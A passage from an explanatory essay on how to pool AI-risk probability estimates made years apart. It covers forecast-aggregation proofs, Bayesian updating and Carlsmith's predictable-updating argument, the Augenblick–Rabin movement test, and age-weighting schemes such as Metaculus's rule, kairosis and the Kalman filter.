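We can also calculate how much averaging reduces accuracy. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, show that using a figure other than the best-informed one worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the two. An equal average of the older estimate p and the newer estimate q is half the gap away from q, so it loses a quarter of the improvement from the new information. In their worst case for averaging, one expert knows nothing and says 50%, while the other has learned the outcome. The average is then 25% or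 75% when it should be 0% or 100%, and the penalty is 0.0625.

A reader who can't tell which expert is better informed has to hedge. Arieli and colleagues' best rule gives more weight to the forecast nearer 0% or 100%, and it limits the expected penalty to 0.0225. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) points out that the penalty falls to zero if the reader can identify and follow the better-informed expert. A survey's date is evidence of which expert that is, but it isn't conclusive.

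### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that both estimates answer the same question, and that whoever made the newer one had all the information behind the older one and updated by Bayes' rule.

The AI-risk surveys often don't meet the requirement that both estimates be answers to the same question. The 2026 expert panel's 5% can't replace the researchers' 5% from 2023, however much the panel knew, because the two figures refer to different events. The undated questions in the Expert Survey come closest to meeting the requirement.

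Newer forecasters are more likely to know the public news behind an older estimate than the arguments behind it. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay write in *Kairosis* that forecasts "always incorporate the previously-available information" behind earlier ones. That is reasonable for public news, since anyone who studies AI in 2026 knows about ChatGPT. But the participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament spent months debating each other's reasons, and a researcher who fills in a questionnaire in 2026 may never have come across those debates.

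People also leave things they know out of their estimates. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a president's re-election from economic indicators alone. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so that their current beliefs reflect mainly the latest signals. If a respondent like that answers a week after a startling AI release, their new estimate won't fully reflect the information behind their older one.

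A newer forecast can be worse than an older one if the forecaster has forgotten earlier evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a program that predicts baseball games from the current score alone. Suppose a team wins every game in which it leads 2–0, and three-quarters of the games in which it leads 2–1. When the score goes from 2–0 to 2–1, the program's estimate that the team will win drops from 100% to 75%. But the team has already led 2–0 in this game, so it will win, and the older forecast was right.

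Coherent updating is the assumption we have the most evidence about, and people often violate it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Either mistake makes the older estimate useful again. Suppose a forecaster at 5% receives news with a likelihood ratio of 2. She should move to 9.5%, but she treats the ratio as 4 and says 17.4%. Averaging the log-odds of her old and new estimates gives the correct 9.5%. If she instead treats a ratio of 4 as 2, she says 9.5% when she should say 17.4%, and averaging in the old 5% moves the result further from the right answer. To use the older estimate well, a reader would need to know which mistake she made.

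### Two forecasters with different evidence

Now suppose the forecasters are different people. Both start from a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. In 2022, A finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 19, so A reports 13.6%. In 2026, B, who has never heard of A's evidence, finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and reports 9.5%.

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the catastrophe will happen, their ratios multiply. The combined odds are 6 to 19, or 24%. A reader who sees only the reports can get the same answer by multiplying the two reported odds and dividing by the prior odds, because both reports already include the prior:

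(3/19 × 2/19) ÷ (1/19) = 6/19.

Taking only the newest estimate would give 9.5%, and the arithmetic mean would be 11.6%. Both are less than half the correct figure of 24%, which no average can reach because both reports are below it. Extremizing is an attempt to correct for this when nobody can list what each forecaster knew.

If B had already known A's evidence, B would have reported 24%. Averaging that with A's 13.6% would lower the result to 18.8%. The multiplication rule would be even further off, at 48.6%, because it would count A's evidence twice.

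A recent estimate may not be based on recent information either. Suppose C answers in 2026 but has not followed AI at all since before 2022, and repeats the prior of 5%. A's four-year-old estimate is then better informed than C's and should replace it.

| What the 2026 forecaster knew | 2022 report | 2026 report | Mean | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only new evidence (B) | 13.6% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 24% |
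| New evidence and A's | 13.6% | 24% | 18.8% | 24% |
| Neither (C) | 13.6% | 5% | 9.3% | 13.6% |

We can't always tell from the numbers alone whether a newer estimate makes an older one redundant. Satopää and colleagues describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads on one flip. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

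Sometimes the reports contain none of the evidence that matters. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, each expert holds a clue that is useless alone, so both say 50%, but the two clues together reveal the answer. It's as if each expert had seen one of two coins and had to predict whether the coins landed differently. No pooling rule can recover the answer from two reports of 50%, so the experts would have to talk to each other.

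For AI risk, I expect the public evidence to be mostly nested, since later researchers know about the earlier models. Private evidence and unpublished arguments are more like A's evidence in the first row. We can't tell from a survey median how much of each kind of evidence the respondents had, or how many of them resembled C.

### Revisions have to average out

The law of iterated expectations also implies that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, so the expected change is zero. A person who expects their probability to rise or fall should already have adjusted it. A quantity whose expected change is always zero is called a *martingale*.

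The *likely* direction of a revision can still be predictable. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. When they find out, that estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. They will probably become more worried, but the expected change is zero because the expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points.

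The rule concerns the forecaster's own expectations, which an outsider may know to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% thinks a startling AI release has a 20% chance in any year if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not. A release would raise the estimate to 9.5%, and a year without one would lower it to 4.5%. The forecaster expects these changes to cancel out on average. But if releases actually happen in half of all years, the estimate will average 7% after one year, and anyone who knows the true frequency can predict the rise. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies such mismatches between the evidence people expect and the evidence they get. In its model, average beliefs can err by drifting towards one answer, strengthening an extreme starting view, or weakening it.

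### Whether to worry in advance

Carlsmith had noticed that new AI models kept alarming people who had expected AI to improve, himself included. He argues that many of them should have been more worried beforehand. His argument has four premises:

1. A rational person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.
2. People who follow AI already expect much more capable systems.
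3. When those systems arrive, many of these people will think a catastrophe much more likely than they say now.
4. They have reason to trust that later judgment, because they will have seen more.

If all four hold, they should raise their estimates now. Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example had imagined the model only vaguely and put the risk at 20% if it turned out scary smart, for an overall estimate of 18%. If seeing the model would really raise the 20% to 50%, their overall estimate should have been 42% from the start. Carlsmith, setting aside the problem of collecting after a catastrophe, adds that they could be talked into a bad bet. They would agree to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. Once that model arrived, they would think the ticket worth $50.

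The first premise limits how likely a large later increase can be. Someone at 5% can't give more than a 50% chance to ever reaching 10%, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their expected later estimates above 5%. In general, the chance that a probability will grow x-fold is at most 1 in x. A superforecaster who in 2022 put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% should have expected at most a 7.6% chance of ever reaching 5%. Carlsmith also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, which allows at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%.

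Carlsmith's own figures failed a check of this kind. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems are built. When he pictured himself facing machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

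The premise about trusting one's later judgment is the easiest to attack. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts the example and says that whether to trust one's future self is a judgment call. He generally trusts his, who will have more data. He would apply the same rule if his future self turned out to be less afraid, so it could lower his estimate of the risk as well as raise it.

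His prediction about future alarm can also be wrong. He notes that people sometimes barely react when AI does something they had expected to find frightening. Beating humans at chess turned out to be weaker evidence about general intelligence than many had thought, and people get used to new machines quickly.

A third objection is that a sensible sceptic may be right to expect their worry to grow. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will rise to 10% before they find out that the waterfall is small. Someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe is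 in a similar position. However, this explains a rise of two points but not a jump to 50%.

Carlsmith also suggests that people should usually expect to move towards what they now believe is true, so sceptics should expect to grow calmer. A theorem in Francetich and Kreps (2014), *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, supports him on average. It shows that if a statement is true, a Bayesian's expected later probability for it is never below the starting one. In the GPT-6 example, if no catastrophe is coming, the average estimate falls from 42% to 37.6%. But even then there is a 69% chance that GPT-6 is scary smart and the estimate rises to 50%, so a sceptic who is right can still be more likely than not to become more worried first.

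The ceiling also assumes that people had a considered view to begin with. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times the first, but the person was guessing and had received no astonishing evidence in between. Carlsmith advises anyone whose old estimate was simply too low to admit the mistake and not keep the new one low for the sake of consistency. A large rise from an old survey estimate could therefore reflect new evidence or a poor first guess, and only in the first case did the old estimate summarize what the respondent knew.

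Many people also report that their worry goes up and down from day to day. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that these people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. A commenter on the essay showed that repeated swings are unlikely under the theory. From 20%, the chance of reaching 30% is at most 2/3, and from 30%, the chance of falling back to 20% is at most 7/8. Ten full cycles therefore have a probability below 0.5%. Endless reversals are proof of bad reasoning, but a few are not, as when someone's AI timeline first shortens and then lengthens.

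### A test that needs no outcomes

Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a statistical test. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. They measure *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

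(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Before the news arrives, p is known and the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Their example tracks the probability that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both land heads. It starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% with the second toss, and movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

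The test doesn't require knowing the right probabilities or even how the question resolved, which makes it attractive for extinction, where scoring is impossible. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to three sets of forecasts on ordinary questions. Coherent updating would produce a ratio of 1 on average.

| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 people on geopolitical questions, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
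| Fangraphs, an algorithm for baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market, on sports events, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.046 |

The human forecasters' estimates moved 20% too much. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, so this looks like a lasting trait. Overreaction to news and neglect of earlier beliefs both produce excess movement, and we can't tell from the ratio which one occurred. In either case, a forecaster's previous answer would deserve some weight alongside the latest one. But these forecasters were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, and their questions resolved within a few years, so the 20% may not apply to AI risk.

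Careless answers also inflate the ratio. If reported probabilities differ randomly from a person's real belief with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the noise adds 0.0008 to the expected movement of each revision. In the safety-technique example, learning itself produced only 0.0021. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, corrects for this noise. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain their result for humans only if answers near 50% had a standard deviation of about 13 points, which they consider implausible.

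Passing the test wouldn't show that the newest estimate is enough on its own. Someone who ignores a piece of news altogether can still pass, because their beliefs are coherent given the news they did take in. For example, C hasn't followed AI for years and never moves from 5%. C's estimates show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so C passes too.

We also can't tell from one person's path whether that person is coherent, because the equality holds on average over everything that might have happened, and we see only one history. In the coin example, a perfect reasoner's movement is either 1/16 or 5/16, never the expected 3/16. By a simple bound, a coherent person who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.95, which would take five swings between 5% and 50%. No path can be rejected for having too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will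 win unless he makes a gaffe. Every quiet day raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, a rational observer's probability may have climbed from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero.

Asking more people helps less than it seems to, because they react to the same news. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating errors on the same event as related, but they had 291 events, whereas AI extinction is a single event. If a thousand researchers all raised their estimates after ChatGPT's release, that would be closer to one observation than to a thousand.

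## Giving older estimates less weight

Readers often can't tell how much of the evidence behind an older estimate was available to a newer forecaster. A common compromise is *age weighting*, which keeps both estimates but gives the older one less weight. Forecasting platforms do this every day, and researchers have tested several versions on questions that have since resolved. Most of those questions were open for weeks or months, so it's unclear how the results apply to estimates made years apart about an event decades away.

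### Half-lives

The simplest version uses exponential weights. An estimate made a years ago gets the weight

w = 2^(−a/h),

where h is the *half-life*, the age at which an estimate counts half as much as a new one. The weighted mean is the sum of each estimate times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose three groups answered the same question about the same end date. The first said 4% ten years ago, the second said 8% four years ago, and the third says 20% today.

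| Half-life | Weight of the 4% | Weight of the 8% | Weight of the 20% | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 | 12.4% |
| 2 years | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 | 17.3% |

The same weights work with the other pooling rules. Averaging log-odds gives about 9%, 11% and 16%.

Hassoun and colleagues derive the exponential shape by assuming that events occasionally make all earlier forecasts worthless. If we knew when the last such event happened, we would give full weight to every forecast made since then and none to the rest. Because we don't know, we can weight each forecast by the probability that no such event has happened since it was made. If these events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, that probability is e^(−λa) for a forecast of age a. This is the hazard-rate formula again, applied to the survival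 of a forecast instead of humanity. The half-life is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. A ten-year half-life therefore corresponds to one such event every 14.4 years on average, and a two-year half-life to one every 2.9 years.

Taken literally, though, this story implies that exponential weights give the old estimates too much influence. With a ten-year half-life, there is a 50% chance that nothing has invalidated any of the three estimates, in which case their plain mean is 10.7%. There is a 26% chance that the last invalidating event came between the first estimate and the second, which leaves 8% and 20%, with a mean of 14%. In the remaining 24% of cases, only the newest estimate, 20%, is still valid. Averaging over the three cases gives 13.8%, compared with the weighted mean of 12.4% in the table. With a two-year half-life, the average is 18.4% and the weighted mean is 17.3%.

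A more basic problem is that news rarely makes earlier forecasts worthless. Hassoun and colleagues concede that their assumption is "never wholly true". How much an older estimate adds depends on whether the newer forecaster had the evidence behind it. We can't learn that from the estimate's age, so age weighting is a poor way to combine evidence. Age weighting is mainly useful for reducing noise, because individual forecasts contain personal errors that partly cancel when more people are included.

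### Freshness against numbers

Suppose each forecaster's personal error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and news has just moved the right answer by 4 points. Four people have forecast since the news and 16 forecast before it. The average of the four new forecasts has a typical error of 5 points. The average of all 20 is 3.2 points out of date, but it has much less random error, so its typical error is only 3.9 points and it's better to keep the old forecasts in this case.

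If the crowd were ten times larger, with 40 new forecasts and 160 old ones, the new forecasts alone would have a typical error of 1.6 points. The full set would have a typical error of 3.3 points, nearly all of it because the old forecasts are out of date. Discarding old forecasts therefore works better for a large crowd than for a small one, where it often increases the error.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, studied this trade-off using data from a competition in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events weeks or months ahead, and from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where the horizon can be several years. Hassoun and colleagues take two rules from that study, exponential discounting and keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts.

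The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, dropped older forecasts when it combined judgments. For each question, it used only the days that contained the most recent k% of forecasts, and chose the k that minimized error on questions from earlier seasons (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). The best k was 20% for a crowd of 430 ordinary forecasters working in teams. For 139 superforecasters, it was 73% when the project averaged probabilities and 53% when it averaged log-odds.

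These figures fit the idea that small groups should keep more of their old forecasts. But superforecasters are also more accurate, so their older forecasts may have been worth more. The gap between 53% and 73% for the same people also suggests that the data didn't determine the best window very precisely.

It's hard to say how much the age weighting contributed to the project's success, because the team always used it alongside other adjustments. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants either to a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, or to a poll that asked for probabilities. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts,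 gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

*Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) writes the 2017 rule as a sum in which each forecast is multiplied by a time factor and a skill factor. They tested it on 375 questions from another tournament. With the time factor alone, the average Brier score was 0.321. Extremizing lowered it only to 0.319, and adding weights for past accuracy lowered it to 0.304. These scores add up the errors on every answer option, so they are higher than the Brier scores defined earlier. Every version included the time factor, so this test doesn't isolate its effect either.

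The choice of forecasters probably matters more than how their forecasts are adjusted. Atanasov and colleagues found that the full set of adjustments improved only slightly on a plain average of each person's latest forecast. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts had a 15% lower Brier score than the ordinary crowd's forecasts with every adjustment applied. Using only each person's latest forecast already favours recent information without needing a half-life, but it requires knowing who made each forecast.

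### Order instead of dates

The forecasting platform Metaculus also keeps only each person's latest forecast. It numbers these from oldest to newest, gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, and publishes the weighted median as its "Community Prediction". A forecast counts half as much as the newest if it is about 13 places behind in a crowd of 100 forecasters, or about 27 places behind in a crowd of 400. This half-life grows with the square root of the crowd's size but shrinks as a share of it, from about 13% to 7%, which is appropriate given the trade-off between using recent forecasts and using many of them.

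This rule depends on the order of the forecasts and ignores their dates. In the example of 4%, 8% and 20%, it gives a weighted median of 8% whether the two older estimates are ten and four years old or ten and four minutes old. This hardly matters on a question that gets frequent forecasts, since people tend to forecast when there is news. On a question that gets few, the newest forecast can be very old and still get the highest weight.

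By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. The limit is about five weeks for a question open for a year and ten years for one open for a century. A forecaster who reaffirms an unchanged 5% has made a new estimate, because they have considered the question again.

*wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, gives a reason to expect large crowds to do well under such a rule. Ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon might beat 200 ordinary ones at first, but the 200 may do better over the next two years because some of them will keep updating. In the Metaculus data, the five people with the best records always did worse as a group than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more top forecasters did better than the rest, but only on questions with fewer than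 200 forecasters. A commenter wondered whether recency explained all of this, since the best forecasters' predictions might often have been older. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of recency from that of crowd size.

### Kairosis, step by step

With a fixed half-life, a forecast loses weight at the same rate whether or not anything has happened since it was made. Hassoun and colleagues, in work that the *International Journal of Forecasting* accepted in 2025, instead try to infer from the forecasts themselves when the crowd last changed its mind. They call their five-step method kairosis, after the Greek *kairos*, a critical moment, as opposed to *chronos*, calendar time.

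1. Put the forecasts in order from 1 to R and assume a fixed chance p that opinion changed in any gap between one forecast and the next. The starting probability that the last change came just after forecast r is p(1 − p)^(R−r), because there must be a change at that point and none in the R − r gaps that follow.
2. For each possible change point, split the forecasts into those before and those after. Sort each group into five bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculate how probable the counts are if all the forecasts in the group came from one unknown distribution.
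3. Multiply these two probabilities by the starting probability from step 1, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1 over all the possible change points. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability that the last change came at each point.
4. Give each forecast a weight equal to the total probability of the change points that precede it. This is the chance that the forecast was made after the last change.
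5. Take the weighted median. Sort the forecasts by value and add up their weights from the lowest forecast until the running total passes half of the overall total.

The calculation in step 2 favours splits that leave agreement on each side. For n forecasts after a possible change, of which n₁ to n₅ fall in the five bins, the probability is

4! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! × n₅! / (n + 4)!.

For three forecasts, the formula gives 1/35 if all fall in one bin, 1/105 if only two share a bin, and 1/210 if all three are in different bins. The forecasts before the change get a version of the formula that penalizes disagreement less, since a long history probably includes several earlier changes of opinion.

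Hassoun and colleagues work through a simulated case with three possible change points, at 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through the period. The latest point starts out three times as probable as the middle one. But splitting the forecasts at the middle point gives two fairly concentrated groups, while splitting them at the latest point leaves a mixture of high and low forecasts in the earlier group. The forecasts are therefore about 78 times as probable if the change came at the middle point as if it came at the latest, and the middle point's final probability is 96%. As a result, forecasts from before the middle point get almost no weight, those between the middle and latest points get a weight of 0.96, and the newest get a weight of 1.

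Their real example is the question of whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. In early August 2017, a burst of forecasts came in and the distribution shifted. On 10 October, kairosis gave weights below 0.25 to forecasts made before the burst and weights between 0.8 and 1 to later ones. The shift coincided with news that Trump's campaign had handed documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference, though the researchers can't show that the news caused it. When the forecasts show no clear change, the weights stay close to exponential ones.

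### The test on 650 questions

Hassoun and colleagues tested kairosis on 650 Metaculus questions, which on average were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. They compared it with weighting all forecasts equally, using only the newest 20%, and applying exponential decay. They scored each rule early, midway and late in the period a question was open. The data didn't identify forecasters, so none of the rules could be limited to each person's latest forecast.

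The researchers report *skill scores*, which compare a rule with a benchmark, here the unweighted median. For the Brier score, skill is 1 − B/B₀, where B is the rule's penalty and B₀ is the benchmark's. A skill of 0 means no improvement over the benchmark, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

| Weights used for the median | Average Brier score | Brier skill | Logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
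| Kairosis | 0.137 | +0.060 | +0.046 |
| Newest 20% | 0.143 | −0.135 | −0.011 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 | −0.040 |

Kairosis was the only rule to beat the unweighted median on skill, by a margin much larger than its reported uncertainty of 0.009. The improvement in ordinary Brier score was small, from 0.143 to 0.137.

The newest 20% matched the benchmark's average Brier score but had clearly negative skill, because the researchers calculated skill separately for each question before averaging. Suppose an event happens after the unweighted median gave it 98% and a rival rule gave it 96%. Both forecasts were good, but the rival's Brier score is four times as large, so its skill is −3. On another question, where the event also happens, the benchmark says 50% and the rival says 80%, which gives the rival a skill of only +0.84. The rival's average skill over the two questions is about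 −1.1, even though its average Brier score is much better. Even a rule that is only slightly less sure than the crowd can therefore lose heavily on skill where the crowd was nearly certain and right, and answering 50% every time earned a skill of −18.7.

Exponential decay did worse on every measure in the table, probably because of its decay rate. The researchers didn't tune the rate for this rule but used kairosis's starting rate of one expected change every ten forecasts. At that rate each forecast has 90% of the weight of the one after it, so the half-life is under seven forecasts, and the newest 22 forecasts hold nine-tenths of the total weight. An average question got about six forecasts a day, so the half-life was roughly one day, and hundreds of older forecasts had almost no weight.

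Kairosis starts from the same rate but is little affected by it, because hundreds of similar forecasts are strong evidence that opinion hasn't changed. Hassoun and colleagues say that their rate was close to the best for the exponential rule too, and warn mainly against faster decay. That is hard to accept without qualification, given their main results. If the decay is slow enough, exponential weights become equal weights, which scored 0.143 against 0.151, so some slower rate would at least have matched the benchmark. The −0.211 is evidence against a half-life of about a day on questions that last for months, but it is only weak evidence about age weighting in general.

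The choice of median or mean had a larger effect than the choice of weights. With weighted means in place of weighted medians, every rule had a Brier skill between −0.45 and −0.69, and exponential decay was ahead of kairosis by less than the uncertainty. In a smaller test on more than 200 questions with numerical answers, kairosis again had the best median, at +0.042, but with an uncertainty of 0.027.

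None of these rules can correct a mistake that the whole crowd shares. The researchers show four questions on which kairosis accurately followed a shift in opinion, but the crowd turned out to be wrong, perhaps because it had overreacted to the news.

### With a handful of surveys

A tournament organizer can choose a half-life by trying several on resolved questions, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Even where outcomes exist, weights fitted to a short record tend to be unstable and the simple mean is often hard to beat, according to the decades of work on combining numerical forecasts reviewed in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026).

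Borrowing a half-life from the tournaments doesn't work either, because we don't know whether to measure an estimate's age in calendar time or as a share of the time to the deadline. The median question in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments lasted 82 days. Ten years is more than 44 times that long, so any window fitted to those questions would exclude a ten-year-old estimate. But for an estimate made in 2016 about the year 2100, ten years is only 12% of the 84 years to the deadline. The equivalent age on an 82-day question is ten days, and few people would discard a ten-day-old forecast with more than two months left. Metaculus's 10% default, applied to a question that opened at the end of 2016 and closed at the end of 2100, would have kept the first forecasts in use until 2025.

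The truth probably lies between these extremes. Forecasts in a tournament improve partly because the deadline gets closer, leaving less time for surprises. For an event in 2100, waiting ten years reduces that time only slightly. But forecasts also improve because people learn more, and people learned a great deal about AI between 2016 and 2026.

Adding older estimates to increase the sample size also helps less with surveys than with tournaments. In a tournament, old forecasts help because the average of a handful of new ones is noisy. If the answers to a survey have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the mean of 1,000 of them has a sampling error of only about 0.6 points, so adding an older survey reduces sampling error very little. An older survey might still help to average out the peculiarities of one questionnaire or one group of respondents. For that purpose, the weights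 need to reflect both how fast opinion drifts and how much surveys differ from one another, and a half-life accounts only for the drift.

The rules designed for crowds also give odd results when there are only three estimates. In the example of 4%, 8% and 20%, the exponentially weighted median is 8% for any half-life above about six and a half years and 20% for any shorter one. Keeping the newest 20% of three estimates means keeping only one. Kairosis can't detect a change in a distribution from three numbers. It could with the individual answers to each survey, but if a new survey reached a more worried group of people, the method would register a change point even though nobody had changed their mind.

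Someone who still wants a half-life has to choose it by judgment. One way is to count the events since 2016 that made earlier estimates of AI risk largely obsolete. A reader who counts only the release of ChatGPT gets a rate of one per decade and a half-life of about seven years, which gives 13.2% in the example, while a reader who counts three such events gets a half-life of 2.3 years and a result of 16.7%. Both counts are defensible, and no outcome will show which is better, so it makes sense to report the pooled figure for several half-lives. In the example, the pooled figure must fall between 10.7% and 20% for any half-life, and if the three estimates had all been 5%, the half-life would make no difference.

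A constant rate is also an odd choice here. The exponential formula is meant for someone who doesn't know when the invalidating events happened. We know when ChatGPT came out, but not whether its release made the older estimates worthless. It's more natural to list the main events, judge the chance that each one invalidated the estimates before it, and weight each estimate by the chance that it survived all the later events. Suppose a reader thinks there's a 50% chance that an event six years ago invalidated earlier estimates and a 30% chance that one two years ago did, and treats the two as independent. The ten-year-old estimate then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, the four-year-old one gets 0.7, and the new one gets 1, for a weighted mean of 13.2%. The weights fall in steps, as they do in kairosis, and an estimate doesn't lose weight in a year when nothing relevant happened.

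## Telling changed opinion from a changed sample

Weighting estimates by age makes sense if old and new ones differ because opinion has changed. But two surveys can also differ because different people answered or because the question changed. Suppose nine in ten respondents to one survey build AI systems and put the risk at 4%, while the other one in ten work on AI safety and put it at 30%. The mean is 6.6%. If safety researchers make up three in ten respondents to the next survey, the mean rises to 11.8%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

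What the rise means depends on why the mix of respondents changed. The profession's average opinion has gone up if the field has hired more safety researchers, but not if safety researchers were simply more willing to reply the second time.

### Drift, survey effects and noise

A simple model separates these causes. For each survey, write

y = x + b + e.

Here y is the survey's result and x is the opinion the reader wants to track, such as that of all AI researchers at the time. Both are in log-odds. The *survey effect* b is a lasting difference from whom the researchers ask and how they word the question. The noise e covers sampling error and careless answers. If a team repeats its survey unchanged, b stays the same and e changes.

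Opinion itself follows a *random walk*. Each year it moves by a random step that averages zero and is independent of earlier steps. The variances of the steps add, so if one year's step has a variance of 0.02, the total drift over six years has a variance of 0.12.

A random walk in log-odds only roughly fits the rule that coherent people can't predict their own revisions, because the rule applies to probabilities. From 5%, a step of 0.75 up or down in log-odds leads to 10% or 2.4%, which average 6.2%. With a variance of 0.02 a year, the discrepancy is about 0.04 percentage points a year, so it hardly matters.

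### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. Leave survey effects aside for the moment. The filter keeps a running estimate of current opinion, m, and the variance of that estimate's error, P. Between surveys m stays where it is, but P grows by the variance of the drift, because opinion may have wandered off. When a new result y arrives, the update is

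new m = old m + K(y − old m), with K = P / (P + noise variance).

K, the gain, is close to 1 when the old estimate is much less certain than the new survey, and close to 0 when it is much more certain. The update shrinks P to (1 − K)P.

The same line can be written as Ky + (1 − K) × old m. Since the old m was itself built this way, the newest survey has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. If surveys come at equal intervals, K settles at the value where each survey removes as much uncertainty as drift adds between surveys. That value satisfies

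K² / (1 − K) = drift variance between surveys / noise variance.

| Drift variance ÷ noise variance | Weight of newest survey | Of the one before | Of the one before that | Half-life, in survey intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 25% | 19% | 14% | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 9/4 | 75% | 19% | 5% | 0.5 |

These are the exponential weights again, but the half-life is now determined by how fast opinion moves compared with how noisy the surveys are.

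The AI surveys are unevenly spaced, so the gain has to change from one to the next. In an example with surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the drift variance is 0.02 a year and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, enough to turn 5% into 6%. The 2016 survey starts with an error variance of 0.04. Six years of drift raise that to 0.16, so the 2022 survey has a gain of 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. The 2023 survey comes only a year later, so its gain is lower, at 0.57. The final weights are 57% for 2023, 35% for 2022 and 9% for 2016.

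Now suppose that three different teams ran these surveys, and that survey effects have a standard deviation of 0.7. An effect of that size doubles the odds, which is about the difference that wording made within the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each team's unknown survey effect adds noise, and the weights become 37%, 35% and 28%. The oldest survey counts three times as much as before, even though opinion drifts just as fast. Averaging over several questionnaires cancels some of their peculiarities, so someone who distrusts all of them has a reason to keep the old surveys.

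### Forecasters who answer once and leave

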